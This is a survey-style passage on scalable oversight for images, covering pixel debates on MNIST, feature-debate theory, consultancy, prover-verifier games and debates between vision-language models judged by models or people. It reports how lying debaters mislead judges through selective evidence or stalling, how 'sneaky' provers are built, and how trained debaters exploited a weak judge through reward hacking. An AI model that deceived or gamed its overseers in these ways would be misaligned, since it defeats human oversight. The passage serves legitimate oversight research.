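The radiologist in the scan example has a skill but cannot explain it. In other cases no person has the skill, and a model learns it from more data than anyone could study. Barnes's *imitative generalisation*, a simplified version of an idea of Christiano's, is meant for these cases. She illustrated it with huskies in snow.

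Given a set D of labelled photographs, developers search for a set of instructions, z, that makes this total as large as possible:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over every photograph x in D and its label y

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The second measures how well people predict the correct labels when they follow the instructions. Asking people about every possible z would take too long, so developers train models to predict both kinds of judgement.

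If two sets of instructions fit the labels equally well, the second term is the same for both, so the more plausible set scores higher. But the second term is summed over every photograph, so with a large enough dataset, a shortcut that fits slightly better could score higher even though people find it implausible.

Imitative generalisation does not replace amplification, because the best z might be too long for anyone to read. People would then need amplification or debate to find the relevant parts. For chest scans, z might be a huge guide to signs of disease, drawn from an archive of patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. H could learn from the guide that haze at the bottom of both lungs matters.

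Text may be a poor way to store such a guide. Barnes's proposal includes the example of a blind person who has to label photographs from written instructions alone. The instructions would be extremely long because they would have to explain how to find edges from the values of individual pixels. Sighted labellers don't need these explanations because they already know how to see, but they have no such ability for a pattern that only the model has learned.

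Developers could instead make z a neural network with notes on what its parts do. They might note that one unit detects dog ears and another detects huskies. The person would run the network on a photograph and use the notes to interpret the result, leaving the low-level vision to the network.

The notes could be false, since someone could label the snow detector "husky detector" and the detector would work just as well on the photographs in D. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that it responds only to snow, not to ears, tails or fur. Imitative generalisation therefore depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

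### Scoring images with yes-or-no questions

Researchers have used decomposition on pictures in a more limited way, to score AI-generated images. They usually split the question and leave the picture whole, which avoids some of the trouble in the hazy lungs example.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, measure how well an image matches the text prompt that produced it. For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the method works as follows:

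1. A language model, GPT-3, picks out the elements of the prompt, such as the dog, the beach and the fact that the dog is wet.
2. It writes two questions about each element. One has the answer "yes", such as "Is the dog wet?", and the other is multiple choice, such as "Is the dog wet or dry?"
3. Another model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the system discards any question where the two models disagree.
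4. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions by looking at the image. The score is the fraction it gets right.

The benchmark contains 4,081 prompts with an average of about six questions each. Hu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. TIFA reached 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, which gives a single score for the similarity between the image and the prompt.

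That is a large improvement, but 0.60 is still far from perfect agreement. Every question counts equally, so an image with a dry dog could still score high because it shows the dog, the beach and the ocean. TIFA also measures only whether the image matches the prompt, which is easy to split into questions because the prompt is already a list of requirements.

Whether people like an image is harder to break down. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, ask 61 yes-or-no questions about each image, grouped under five broad qualities. They collected about three million human answers and trained a vision-language model to give similar ones. The overall score is

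R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₁a₆₁

where each a is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The researchers set the weights w by fitting the scores to 44,000 human choices between pairs of images. Anyone can read the weights and see which answers raised or lowered a score.

On HPDv2, an existing set of human preferences, VisionReward agreed with people 81.7% of the time, while the best model that gives a single score without answering questions reached 83.5%. On the paper's own image pairs, excluding ties, VisionReward scored 59.5% and the next best method 57.6%. Guessing would get about 50%. VisionReward's lead was larger on the paper's video pairs, where it scored 72.1% and the next best method 62.5%.

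Splitting a visual preference into questions can therefore work about as well as judging it in one step, and sometimes better. Accuracy also rose as Xu and colleagues used more questions. The 61 questions may still not capture everything people care about, since the score did not match people's preferences on many pairs.

Xu and colleagues also used the scores to train image and video generators. They found that ordinary preference data could bias a generator on particular qualities, so they trained on a pair only if the preferred image scored at least as well as the other on every quality.

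TIFA and VisionReward break evaluation into subquestions, but neither trains a model by iterated amplification. In amplification, the model that answers the subquestions learns from the combined answer and then helps with harder questions. VisionReward instead uses its combined score to train a separate generator, so the model that answers its 61 questions does not improve from this training.

### Training models to split up visual questions

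Some recent work trains a vision-language model on its own improved answers. *OpenVLThinker* (2025) alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised learning on image questions. After one round of reinforcement learning, the researchers collect about 5,000 examples of the model's reasoning, train on them, and then apply reinforcement learning again. After the second round, the model scored 69.4% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, compared with 68.5% for the original model.

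The repeated training resembles amplification, but the improvement in each round comes from reinforcement learning rather than from an overseer who splits up questions and consults the current model, as it would in amplification.

*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes decomposition part of training by giving the model a positive reward only if it produces subquestions and answers them. This is closer to amplification in one respect, but the model chooses its own subquestions. Christiano and colleagues rely on the human to choose them because their method has no other definition of a good answer.

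An overseer who works only with the model's written replies also needs those replies to reflect the picture. *From Perception to Cognition* (2025), a survey of visual reasoning in AI models, reports that early text-only reasoning methods tended to produce reasoning that stopped matching the image. The model could start with a wrong plan for answering the question because it hadn't checked the image when making the plan. The survey also warns against training a model to imitate a single "correct" way of splitting a question, which could be a problem for H′.

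*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) offers a partial check. The model writes a description of the image that is supposed to contain everything relevant to the question, then answers from the description alone. The description earns a reward if the answer is correct. For the chest scan, a description that listed lumps but left out the haze could pass if the question was about lumps and fail if it was about the health of the lungs. But a description that included the right answer could pass even if the rest of it was wrong. The check also requires developers to know the right answer, and amplification is meant for questions where they don't.

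## Debate by revealing pixels

Amplification is hard to apply to a picture when nobody knows which subquestions to ask. In a debate, the agents choose which parts of the picture the judge sees, so the judge does not need a plan for dividing it up. Irving and colleagues tested this in 2018 with debaters that could only state a label and reveal pixels.

### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

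The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. OpenAI described the image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale, and each pixel as one for a point in a natural-language discussion.

Before any debates took place, Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, to predict the digit in an image from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It reached 59.4% accuracy. Another judge, trained on four pixels, reached 48.2%.

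These two figures are the judge's baseline accuracy when nobody selects the pixels for it. Guessing among the ten digits would give about 10%.

The researchers then fixed the judge and ran debates as follows:

1. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The researchers assign these roles.
2. Both debaters state their digits.
3. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, until the judge has four or six.
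4. The judge's network gives every digit a score. The debater whose digit scores higher wins, and the other eight scores do not count.

Neither debater can lie about a pixel, because the game reveals its true value. The liar can mislead only by choosing which pixels to reveal. If the image shows a 4 and the liar is arguing for a 9, it can reveal parts of the strokes that the two digits share.

The debaters were search programs, not language models or other neural networks. They chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations of the game, used the judge's network to score the final set of pixels in each one, and picked the move it had explored most. It needed no training, and its only knowledge of digits came from the judge's scores.

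Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit. The judge picked the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the liar won if that digit was wrong. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels | First to move | Liar does not commit | Liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
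| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With commitment, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted an image as a success only if the honest debater won all nine. This ruled out the possibility that the improvement came from giving the judge two options instead of ten, because coin-flip verdicts would produce a success on only about one image in 512.

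Making the liar commit to a digit helps the honest debater because the liar cannot switch to another digit later. A liar that has not committed can start by making a 4 look like a 9, then switch to 7 if the honest debater's pixels rule out 9. With four pixels, the honest debater barely beat the baseline when it moved first against a liar that was free to switch.

Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater therefore could not rule out an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

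The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage in a debate without sentences, a language model or pretraining on text. The researchers told one debater to be honest and gave it the right answer, so the experiment does not show that agents would discover this advantage themselves. The debaters also had full access to the judge's network while they planned their moves, which no debater has with a human judge.

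### A model of when the truth wins

Six pixels are often enough to identify a digit, but other questions depend on more evidence than the debaters have time to reveal. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study this problem with a mathematical model called *feature debate*, which they based on the MNIST experiment.

A world *w* is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number from 0 to 1. For an image, the features could be the brightness of each pixel. The answer to a question is the value of some function *f* of the world, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, *f* is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

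Both debaters know the whole world. They give answers a₁ and a₂ and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each world is and updates them correctly on each feature. The judge's final estimate, written f̂, is the expected value of *f* given everything the debaters have revealed. The payoff to the first debater is

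u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second debater gets the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants the estimate to end up closer to its own answer than to its opponent's. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of *f*.

Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature. The judge can check any one feature, so a debater that lied would lose as soon as its opponent pointed it out. They also assume that the judge ignores that the debaters chose the features strategically. The MNIST judge had the same weakness, since it learned from random pixels.

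If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can reveal all of them without help, and the judge's estimate will be exactly right whatever the opponent does.

One extra feature can be enough to change this. Suppose every pixel in an image is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others. The question is whether three particular pixels are all white, and they are. Each debater can reveal two pixels. Alice gives the true answer, 1, and reveals two of the three white pixels. Bob answers ½ and reveals two pixels from elsewhere in the image. The judge still doesn't know the colour of the third pixel, so the estimate is ½. Alice's payoff is

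|½ − ½| − |½ − 1| = −½

and she loses by telling the truth. If each debater could reveal three pixels, Alice could show all three white ones. The estimate would be 1, and she would win by ½.

The error is larger if each pixel's brightness is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the question is whether all three pixels are exactly 1. A random brightness has probability 0 of being exactly 1, so the judge's estimate stays at 0 until Alice has shown all three pixels. With only two turns each, the best answer for either debater is 0, which is completely wrong.

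Parity is also a bad question for feature debate, although the debaters could settle it quickly by halving when they could make claims about whole regions. If they can only reveal pixels, and each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the judge learns nothing about the answer until every pixel is visible, because the last hidden pixel could still make the total odd or even. The picture, the question and the judge's patience could be the same in both games, so the difference comes from what the debaters can claim.

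A dishonest debater can also stall. In one of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, the dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the judge's estimate drops to 0. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. If there are enough such problems, the debate ends before the honest debater has finished its case.

### Weak clues and strong clues

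Many visual judgements combine several features of an image, none of which is decisive. Kovařík and Carey model this case by treating the features as independent evidence. Each feature then multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed amount, and each debater does best by revealing the strongest evidence for its own side.

An honest debater can run out of turns when the evidence for the right answer is spread across many weak features. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a patient has a lung disease. Ten features of the scan each double the odds of disease, and two features each divide them by eight. Together, the twelve features give odds of 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1 in favour of disease. If each debater can reveal only two features, the judge's odds are 4 to 64, or 16 to 1 against. This could happen with the disease that makes both lungs slightly hazy, because each patch of haze is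 weak evidence.

In the model, a short debate is also enough in some cases. If the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, each side's next piece can be no stronger than its last, so the judge can stop once the losing side can no longer catch up. If a few features account for most of the answer and the rest matter less and less, the debate gets close to the truth long before the debaters have revealed everything.

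Kovařík and Carey suggest a test that does not require knowing the right answer. If swapping the order of the debaters changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. On MNIST with four pixels, when the liar did not commit to a digit, the honest debater did 17.4 percentage points better moving second than moving first. When the liar did commit, the gap was 2.9 points. Debates with commitment were therefore more trustworthy by this test, and they were also more accurate.

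### Training a classifier on the results of debates

The debaters in the 2018 experiment did not learn, so the experiment tested the debate game but not debate as a training method. Kovařík tested the training method in 2019, in work that Kovařík and Carey cite as a demonstration of how to train an image classifier with debate.

The classifier is a neural network that sees a whole MNIST image, but never the correct label, and proposes a digit. One debater then defends that digit against an opponent that does not have to commit to an alternative. If the proposed digit wins, training makes the classifier more likely to give that answer. If it loses, the classifier does not learn from that image.

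Training was stable, and the classifier became more accurate than the debates it learned from. Kovařík and his collaborators thought this was probably because some of the errors in the debates cancelled out. A network trained on thousands of verdicts can learn the general pattern without reproducing all of the mistakes, provided the mistakes are not all biased in the same direction.

This was a small case of a weak judge supervising a stronger system, since the judge saw six pixels and the classifier saw all of them. But the judge had learned from correctly labelled digits, so the classifier still learned from those labels indirectly. The debaters were also weak, trying only 100 continuations before each move, and the researchers expected that training on debates with random pixels would give a similar result. The experiment therefore shows that the training loop can work, but gives little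 evidence of how much skilled debating adds to it.

### Is the second debater necessary?

Irving and colleagues compared debate with showing the judge random pixels. A single agent that chose pixels to support its answer might have helped the judge as much as debate did. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy* and now often compare debate with it.

*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a follow-up to the MNIST experiment, compares debate with consultancy. It divides each image into 36 cells and lets the judge see four. In consultancy, one agent names a label and chooses all four cells. In debate, the first agent names a label and chooses two cells, and a second agent chooses the other two to make that label look wrong.

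The first agent sees the whole image and, without being told to be honest, names the label it can best defend to the judge. The main measure is how often that label is correct. This test is more demanding than the 2018 one because the agent has no incentive to name the correct label unless that label is the easiest to defend.

The researchers used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The judges in the table had learned from random cells and did not change during the debates. The agents searched every possible line of play.

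| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees one random set of four cells | 60.6% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| Judge's scores averaged over every set of four cells | 93.5% | 79.4% | 49.1% |
| Consultancy | 90.4% | 72.6% | 40.9% |
| Debate, one turn each | 95.3% | 79.5% | 47.8% |
| Classifier that sees the whole image | 99.2% | 90.5% | 70.9% |

Debate beat consultancy on all three datasets. The gap was wider on images altered to remove simple statistical cues. On altered MNIST, debate scored 93.0% and consultancy 72.0%. Consultancy also got worse as the agent searched better, because a better search finds the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. In debate, a second agent controls half of the cells, which makes those sets hard to reach.

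But debate did little better than averaging the judge's scores over every possible set of cells, which needs no debaters, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the second agent mostly protects the judge from manipulation, and that these results do not show the benefit that complexity theory predicts.

Averaging works well here because a random part of a digit usually contains some useful information. Four random lines from a long book would rarely answer a specific question about it. The comparison weakens the evidence from pixel debates but may not apply to problems where useful information is rare.

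The researchers also trained judges on the cells that the agents chose, so these judges could learn how each game worked and discount misleading evidence. When the judges could also see the first agent's label, consultancy scored 94.4% on MNIST and the best version of debate scored 94.1%. Training had removed most of the weaknesses that the second agent protected the judge from. This training would be hard to copy in real oversight because the judge learned from correct labels, which developers don't have when they use debate.

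The original rules let both agents name the same label, which caused a problem in one version of the game. If the second agent expects any other label to lose, its best move is to name the same label as the first. The payoff is then zero whatever cells they reveal, so neither agent has a reason to reveal useful ones. When the judge could not see the labels, its accuracy fell to about 58%, slightly below its accuracy with random cells. The researchers solve this by having the second agent name its label only after both agents have revealed their cells.

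### Provers and verifiers

Other researchers have kept a single persuader and tried to train the judge to resist it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *prover-verifier game*, in which a powerful prover always tries to make a weaker verifier answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, so their goals conflict only when the correct answer is "no".

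A good verifier needs two properties from the theory of mathematical proofs: *completeness*, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and *soundness*, meaning that no prover can ever convince it of a false one.

Anil and colleagues tried this on images that are ten by ten grids of red and blue squares. Each image contains a plus sign, three squares wide, and the verifier has to decide whether the plus is the target colour. The verifier can process only part of the image, while the prover sees all of it and sends a short list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning at first, but during training the two networks come to use them as coordinates. The prover sends the location of a plus of the target colour if there is one. Otherwise it sends the location of the most convincing patch it can find, which the verifier looks at and rejects.

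To test whether the verifier was checking the evidence, the researchers stopped training it and then tried to fool it. In one test they kept training the prover. In another they adjusted the numbers in each message directly until the verifier was as close as possible to accepting it. The verifier still recognised every true case and scored between 0.99 and 1 on resisting false ones. Another verifier, which had trained with a prover that was always helpful and so had never needed to learn to reject misleading messages, scored 0 on resisting false cases.

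The order in which the prover and verifier commit to their strategies affects what the game can guarantee. If the verifier commits first, before it knows which problem it will face, the best strategies always give a complete and sound checking method. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, so the prover's best strategy is to send nothing informative. If both commit at once, a good checking method is one stable outcome, but another is that the verifier ignores the prover. These results describe ideal play, and Anil and colleagues warn that a system might behave unexpectedly if developers deploy it before training has reached that point.

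In this game the verifier has to find the flaw in a false proof by itself, whereas a debate judge can rely on the opponent to expose it. The game suits questions where a "yes" has a short proof, such as the location of a plus sign. A prover could not show that an image had no plus by sending a single location. The game lets a network that sees little use the help of one that sees more, but the verifier in the experiment learned from correct answers. Developers who used the game to train a verifier to check a strong system would therefore need problems with known answers.

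More recent versions use written solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains one language model to play both a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one that argues for wrong answers. The verifier only has to resist sneaky provers from the same family of models, which is a weaker requirement than resisting every possible prover. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a fixed model to solve the problem and a prover to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. This can be useful even when the solver is wrong, because a checkable solution can reveal the wrong answer.

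*Advocacy Learning* (2019) also uses images and gives every possible label its own advocate. Each advocate argues for its label with an attention map, which highlights some regions of the image more than others, instead of with single pixels. A judge then predicts the label from all the maps. The whole system learns from labelled images, so it is a way to build a classifier and does not help a judge supervise a system on questions whose answers nobody knows.

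### What a pixel cannot say

A revealed pixel shows the judge only one point, but debaters often need to make claims about points the judge has not seen. To show that a digit is a 5 and not an 8, an honest debater would like to claim that its lower left side has a gap. Even if the rules allowed debaters to reveal black pixels, each one would show only that a single point was empty. A claim about the whole gap would be much more efficient, because the opponent could refute it with one white pixel and would have to concede it otherwise. Debaters could state this claim with only a set of coordinates and a colour, so a simple formal language would be enough.

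Claims of this kind also let the debaters establish many facts without using up their pixels. In the cat-or-dog game of Irving and colleagues, each debater can reveal only one pixel. If Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob knows she is lying, he can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can take his silence as an admission that she is right. The researchers found it very hard to lie when they played this game, but they did not run a formal experiment.

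A debater who can only reveal pixels also cannot give reasons. They can reveal a brown patch but cannot say that it is a dog's ear. Kovařík and Carey point out that such claims commit a debater to further facts about the picture, so a false story becomes harder to maintain as these commitments accumulate. In the MNIST game, only the judge's network connects the pixels to the digit, and neither debater can correct it if it has learned the wrong connection.

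A debater also cannot object to its opponent's choice of evidence. If the liar reveals only strokes that a 4 and a 9 share, the honest debater can answer with a more useful pixel but cannot point out what the liar is doing. The judge weighs the liar's pixels as if they were chosen at random. Kovařík and Carey suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, although they note that this could be harder to judge than the original question. Such a debate would also need a medium in which debaters can refer to each other's moves.

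Adding a channel for messages may not be enough to fix these problems. In one experiment in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the agents attached one bit to every cell they revealed. The bits had no preset meaning, but the judge could learn to interpret them during training. In debates with one turn each, the judge's accuracy on altered pictures of clothes was 71.9% with the bits and 71.7% without them. On CIFAR-10 it was 45.4% with them and 45.9% without. The agents did use the bits, but mostly to repeat the first agent's label, which the judge could already see. Four bits may be too few to carry a useful argument. The agents also had to invent a meaning for every symbol, while debaters that use words start with meanings the judge already knows.

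## Debate in words about images

Two vision-language models can debate a picture in ordinary sentences. Unlike the agents that only revealed pixels, they can give reasons, but they can also make false claims, such as describing a dog's ear that isn't in the picture.

### Two sighted debaters and a blind judge

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested debate with a judge that could not see the picture, a text-only language model with 32 billion parameters. The debaters were four vision-language models with about seven billion parameters each: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL.

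The questions came from three benchmarks. MME has yes-or-no questions about perception and simple reasoning, MathVista has mathematical questions about figures, and MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects. For each pair of debaters, the experiment worked as follows:

1. Both models answer every question on their own, and the researchers keep only the questions on which they disagree.
2. Each model describes the image in words.
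3. Each model argues for its own answer, then replies to the other in a second round.
4. The judge reads the question, the descriptions and the arguments, and chooses an answer. On multiple-choice questions it may reject both debaters' answers.

In the MNIST experiment, the researchers told one debater to defend a wrong digit. Here each debater defends the answer it gave on its own, so neither has to be assigned a position, and the method works for questions with more than two options. But if both models give the same wrong answer, no debate takes place and the mistake is not corrected.

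The judge cannot check an observation against the image, so Adhikari and Lapata tell it how to assess the text. The judge lists each debater's observations and scores each one from 1 to 3 for relevance, plausibility and detail. It keeps the observations that get full marks on all three, then checks them against the same debater's description of the image.

The table shows accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with another. In consultancy, the judge questioned one model, which argued for its own answer.

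| Expert | Expert's own answer | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The rise of 28.6 points for Molmo-O overstates the effect of the arguments. Molmo-O was usually wrong when it disagreed with another model, so a judge could gain a lot just by picking the other model's answer more often. The row for Qwen2.5-VL is a harder test. A judge who always trusted Qwen2.5-VL would be right on 55.0% of these questions, and with debate the judge was right on 60.5%. Adding the second debater improved on consultancy by only 0.6 points.

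Debate also did badly when one expert was much better than the other. Adhikari and Lapata report that both debate and consultancy made the answers worse for Molmo-O against Qwen2.5-VL on MME, presumably because the judge sometimes overruled the better expert. Debate was most useful on MMMU, where all four models had low accuracy.

The experiment does not show how much the arguments mattered compared with the descriptions. A judge that read two descriptions of the image and no arguments might have done nearly as well, but the study did not include that comparison.

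The judge's only disadvantage relative to the debaters was also that it lacked information about the image. It had more than four times as many parameters as they did, and its developers had trained it on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, so it may well have been better than the debaters at spotting a bad argument. A person who supervises a much more capable system would both lack information and be worse at spotting bad arguments.

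### How often the experts won

For oversight, an expert should win when it is right and lose when it is wrong. Adhikari and Lapata therefore compare each expert's accuracy with its win rate:

win rate = (disagreements in which the judge chose the expert's answer) ÷ (all its disagreements)

An expert is called "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right, and "evasive" if it wins less often than it is right. These labels describe results and do not imply that the expert intended to mislead anyone.

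In debate, the experts' win rates generally rose with their accuracy, and a line fitted to the results came close to the ideal of equal win rate and accuracy. But LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the datasets where it was more accurate. In consultancy, every expert except Qwen2.5-VL won much more often than it was right.

Part of this difference follows from the rules. When two debaters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right and exactly one wins, so their average win rate must equal their average accuracy. Two consultants who argue for opposite answers in separate sessions can both win. Nearly half of the debates (4,058 of 8,659) were about MME's yes-or-no questions. The tendency of more accurate experts to win more is more informative, because the rules do not guarantee it.

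### Training on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata then used the debates to train vision-language models without using correct answers supplied by people. For each debate, a language model turned the judge's verdict into an explanation written as if by someone who could see the image. They trained a model to produce that explanation from the image and the question.

They did this with LLaVA-OneVision and with LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model that had not taken part in the debates. They tested each model on a benchmark that they had left out of its training. Average accuracy over the three benchmarks changed as follows:

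| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancies | Trained on debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.2% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

Training on debates therefore added 6.8 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 4.3 points for LLaVA-OneVision. The largest gain was on MathVista, where LLaVA-1.5 rose from 33.7% to 44.4%.

Some of this improvement could come from imitating a larger model that reasons well. Imitation probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same judge also wrote the consultancy verdicts, and those made LLaVA-1.5 slightly worse. LLaVA-1.5 also learned from answers that stronger models had defended, so its improvement is not evidence that debate can make a model more accurate than the best debater. LLaVA-OneVision's improvement is better evidence, because only Qwen2.5-VL started out more accurate.

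This training was supervised learning from explanations, not reinforcement learning on the debate game, in which debaters are rewarded for winning and change their behaviour to win more. The experiment therefore cannot show whether training to win would make these models describe images more honestly. Adhikari and Lapata leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### A judge that can see the picture

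A year earlier, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind had included images in a large study of debate, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. The image task used MMMU questions with all but one of the wrong answers removed.

The judge and the debaters all had access to the image. Gemini 1.5 Pro played every role because it was the only model in the study that could process images. Each debate lasted three rounds. On each turn, a debater wrote four versions of its argument and submitted the one it rated most persuasive.

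The judge's accuracy after a debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy without help (p = 0.11). If debate had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 11% of the time. Consultancy did worse than debate. The main text calls this difference significant for images, but an appendix lists the image task as an exception to the significant differences between the two methods.

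When Gemini answered directly, it got 71% of the image questions right, compared with 84% of the text questions that came without a source article. With 128 questions, the image accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Kenton and colleagues also had Gemini argue for the answer it had chosen itself. On images, judges were then roughly as accurate overall with debate as with consultancy. Across the whole study, judges in consultancy tended to accept the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong, while judges in debate were much better at noticing a wrong choice but more likely to reject a right one. If developers used the verdicts for training, consultancy would be more likely than debate to reinforce the model's existing errors.

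The image result provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model, because the judge and the debaters were the same model with the same information. On text questions without an article, debate lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy when it judged copies of itself. GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, did better with debate than without it (p = 0.037), but it could not take part in the image task.

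Adhikari and Lapata write that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to investigate debate in multimodal settings, which combine text with images or other media. The claim is too broad, because the study by Kenton and colleagues, which they cite, has an image task. *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (2024) had also used a vision-language model for both the debaters and the judge, and *MAD-Sherlock* (2024) had applied debate between several agents to visual misinformation. Compared with Kenton and colleagues, Adhikari and Lapata added a judge without access to the image, debaters that were different models, and training on the results.

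### Quotations can be checked, but descriptions can't

Research on debate about text also uses blind judges. In a common design, the debaters argue about a question on an article that only they can read. When a debater quotes a passage, a program searches the article for those exact words and marks the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge can therefore tell whether a quotation is real, but a debater can still quote selectively.

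Kenton and colleagues used this tool in three tasks. Most judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when answering without the article. They were most accurate when they read the article themselves.

The quotations may matter more than the arguments around them. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges who saw only verified quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that people supervising a very advanced system would have a tool for verifying quotations. If most of the benefit comes from verified evidence, results from these text debates may not carry over to pictures.

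A program cannot check a sentence about a picture by searching the picture for an exact match. In one of Adhikari and Lapata's debates, the image was a map of the United States on which darker states had more hospital beds per person. Molmo-O and Molmo-D took opposite sides on whether New Jersey had a higher value than Georgia. Each kept its answer but changed its description of the map between rounds. The debater defending "no" first said that Georgia was darker, then that New Jersey was darker. The debater defending "yes" first said that New Jersey was darker, then that it was lighter.

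The judge could determine from the transcript that both debaters had contradicted themselves, but it could not determine which state was darker because it could not see the map, where the difference was obvious.

Checking for consistency catches some inventions. In a debate about the number of grey cars in an image, the judge discounted one side's claims because that debater's description had mentioned only clouds and sky. A debater that invents the same car in its description and in its arguments would pass this check. Cross-examining separate copies of the debater would also miss an error that every copy made. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description could mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

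### Human judges and trained debaters in text debates

All the image debates described so far used models as judges, and the evidence about human judges comes from text debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them were likely to know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

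The participants were in a position much like the blind judge's, because they were not experts and had to decide which of two confident accounts to believe. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers designed the experiment so that about half of the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

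Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The change in consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not significant. So debate helped people even without verified quotations, although 57.6% is modest when random guessing would give 50%. When several people's judgements were combined by a weighted vote, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The same debates did not reliably help AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Results from human judges may therefore be a poor guide to AI judges, and vice versa. The gap could be large in image debates, because a person with normal eyesight may immediately see what a model gets wrong.

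*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier consultancy experiments in which people judged consultants who had access to a hidden text. Many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant describing an image can do this by not mentioning part of it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up whatever the first debater left out.

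Researchers have also trained text debaters by reinforcement learning, which nobody did in the image studies above. Carro and colleagues summarise several results. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training debaters through self-play, where a model debates copies of itself, made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues reported in 2026 that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 study found that, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

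*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate helps a weaker judge give more accurate rewards for a stronger model's text answers. It also cites work on four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

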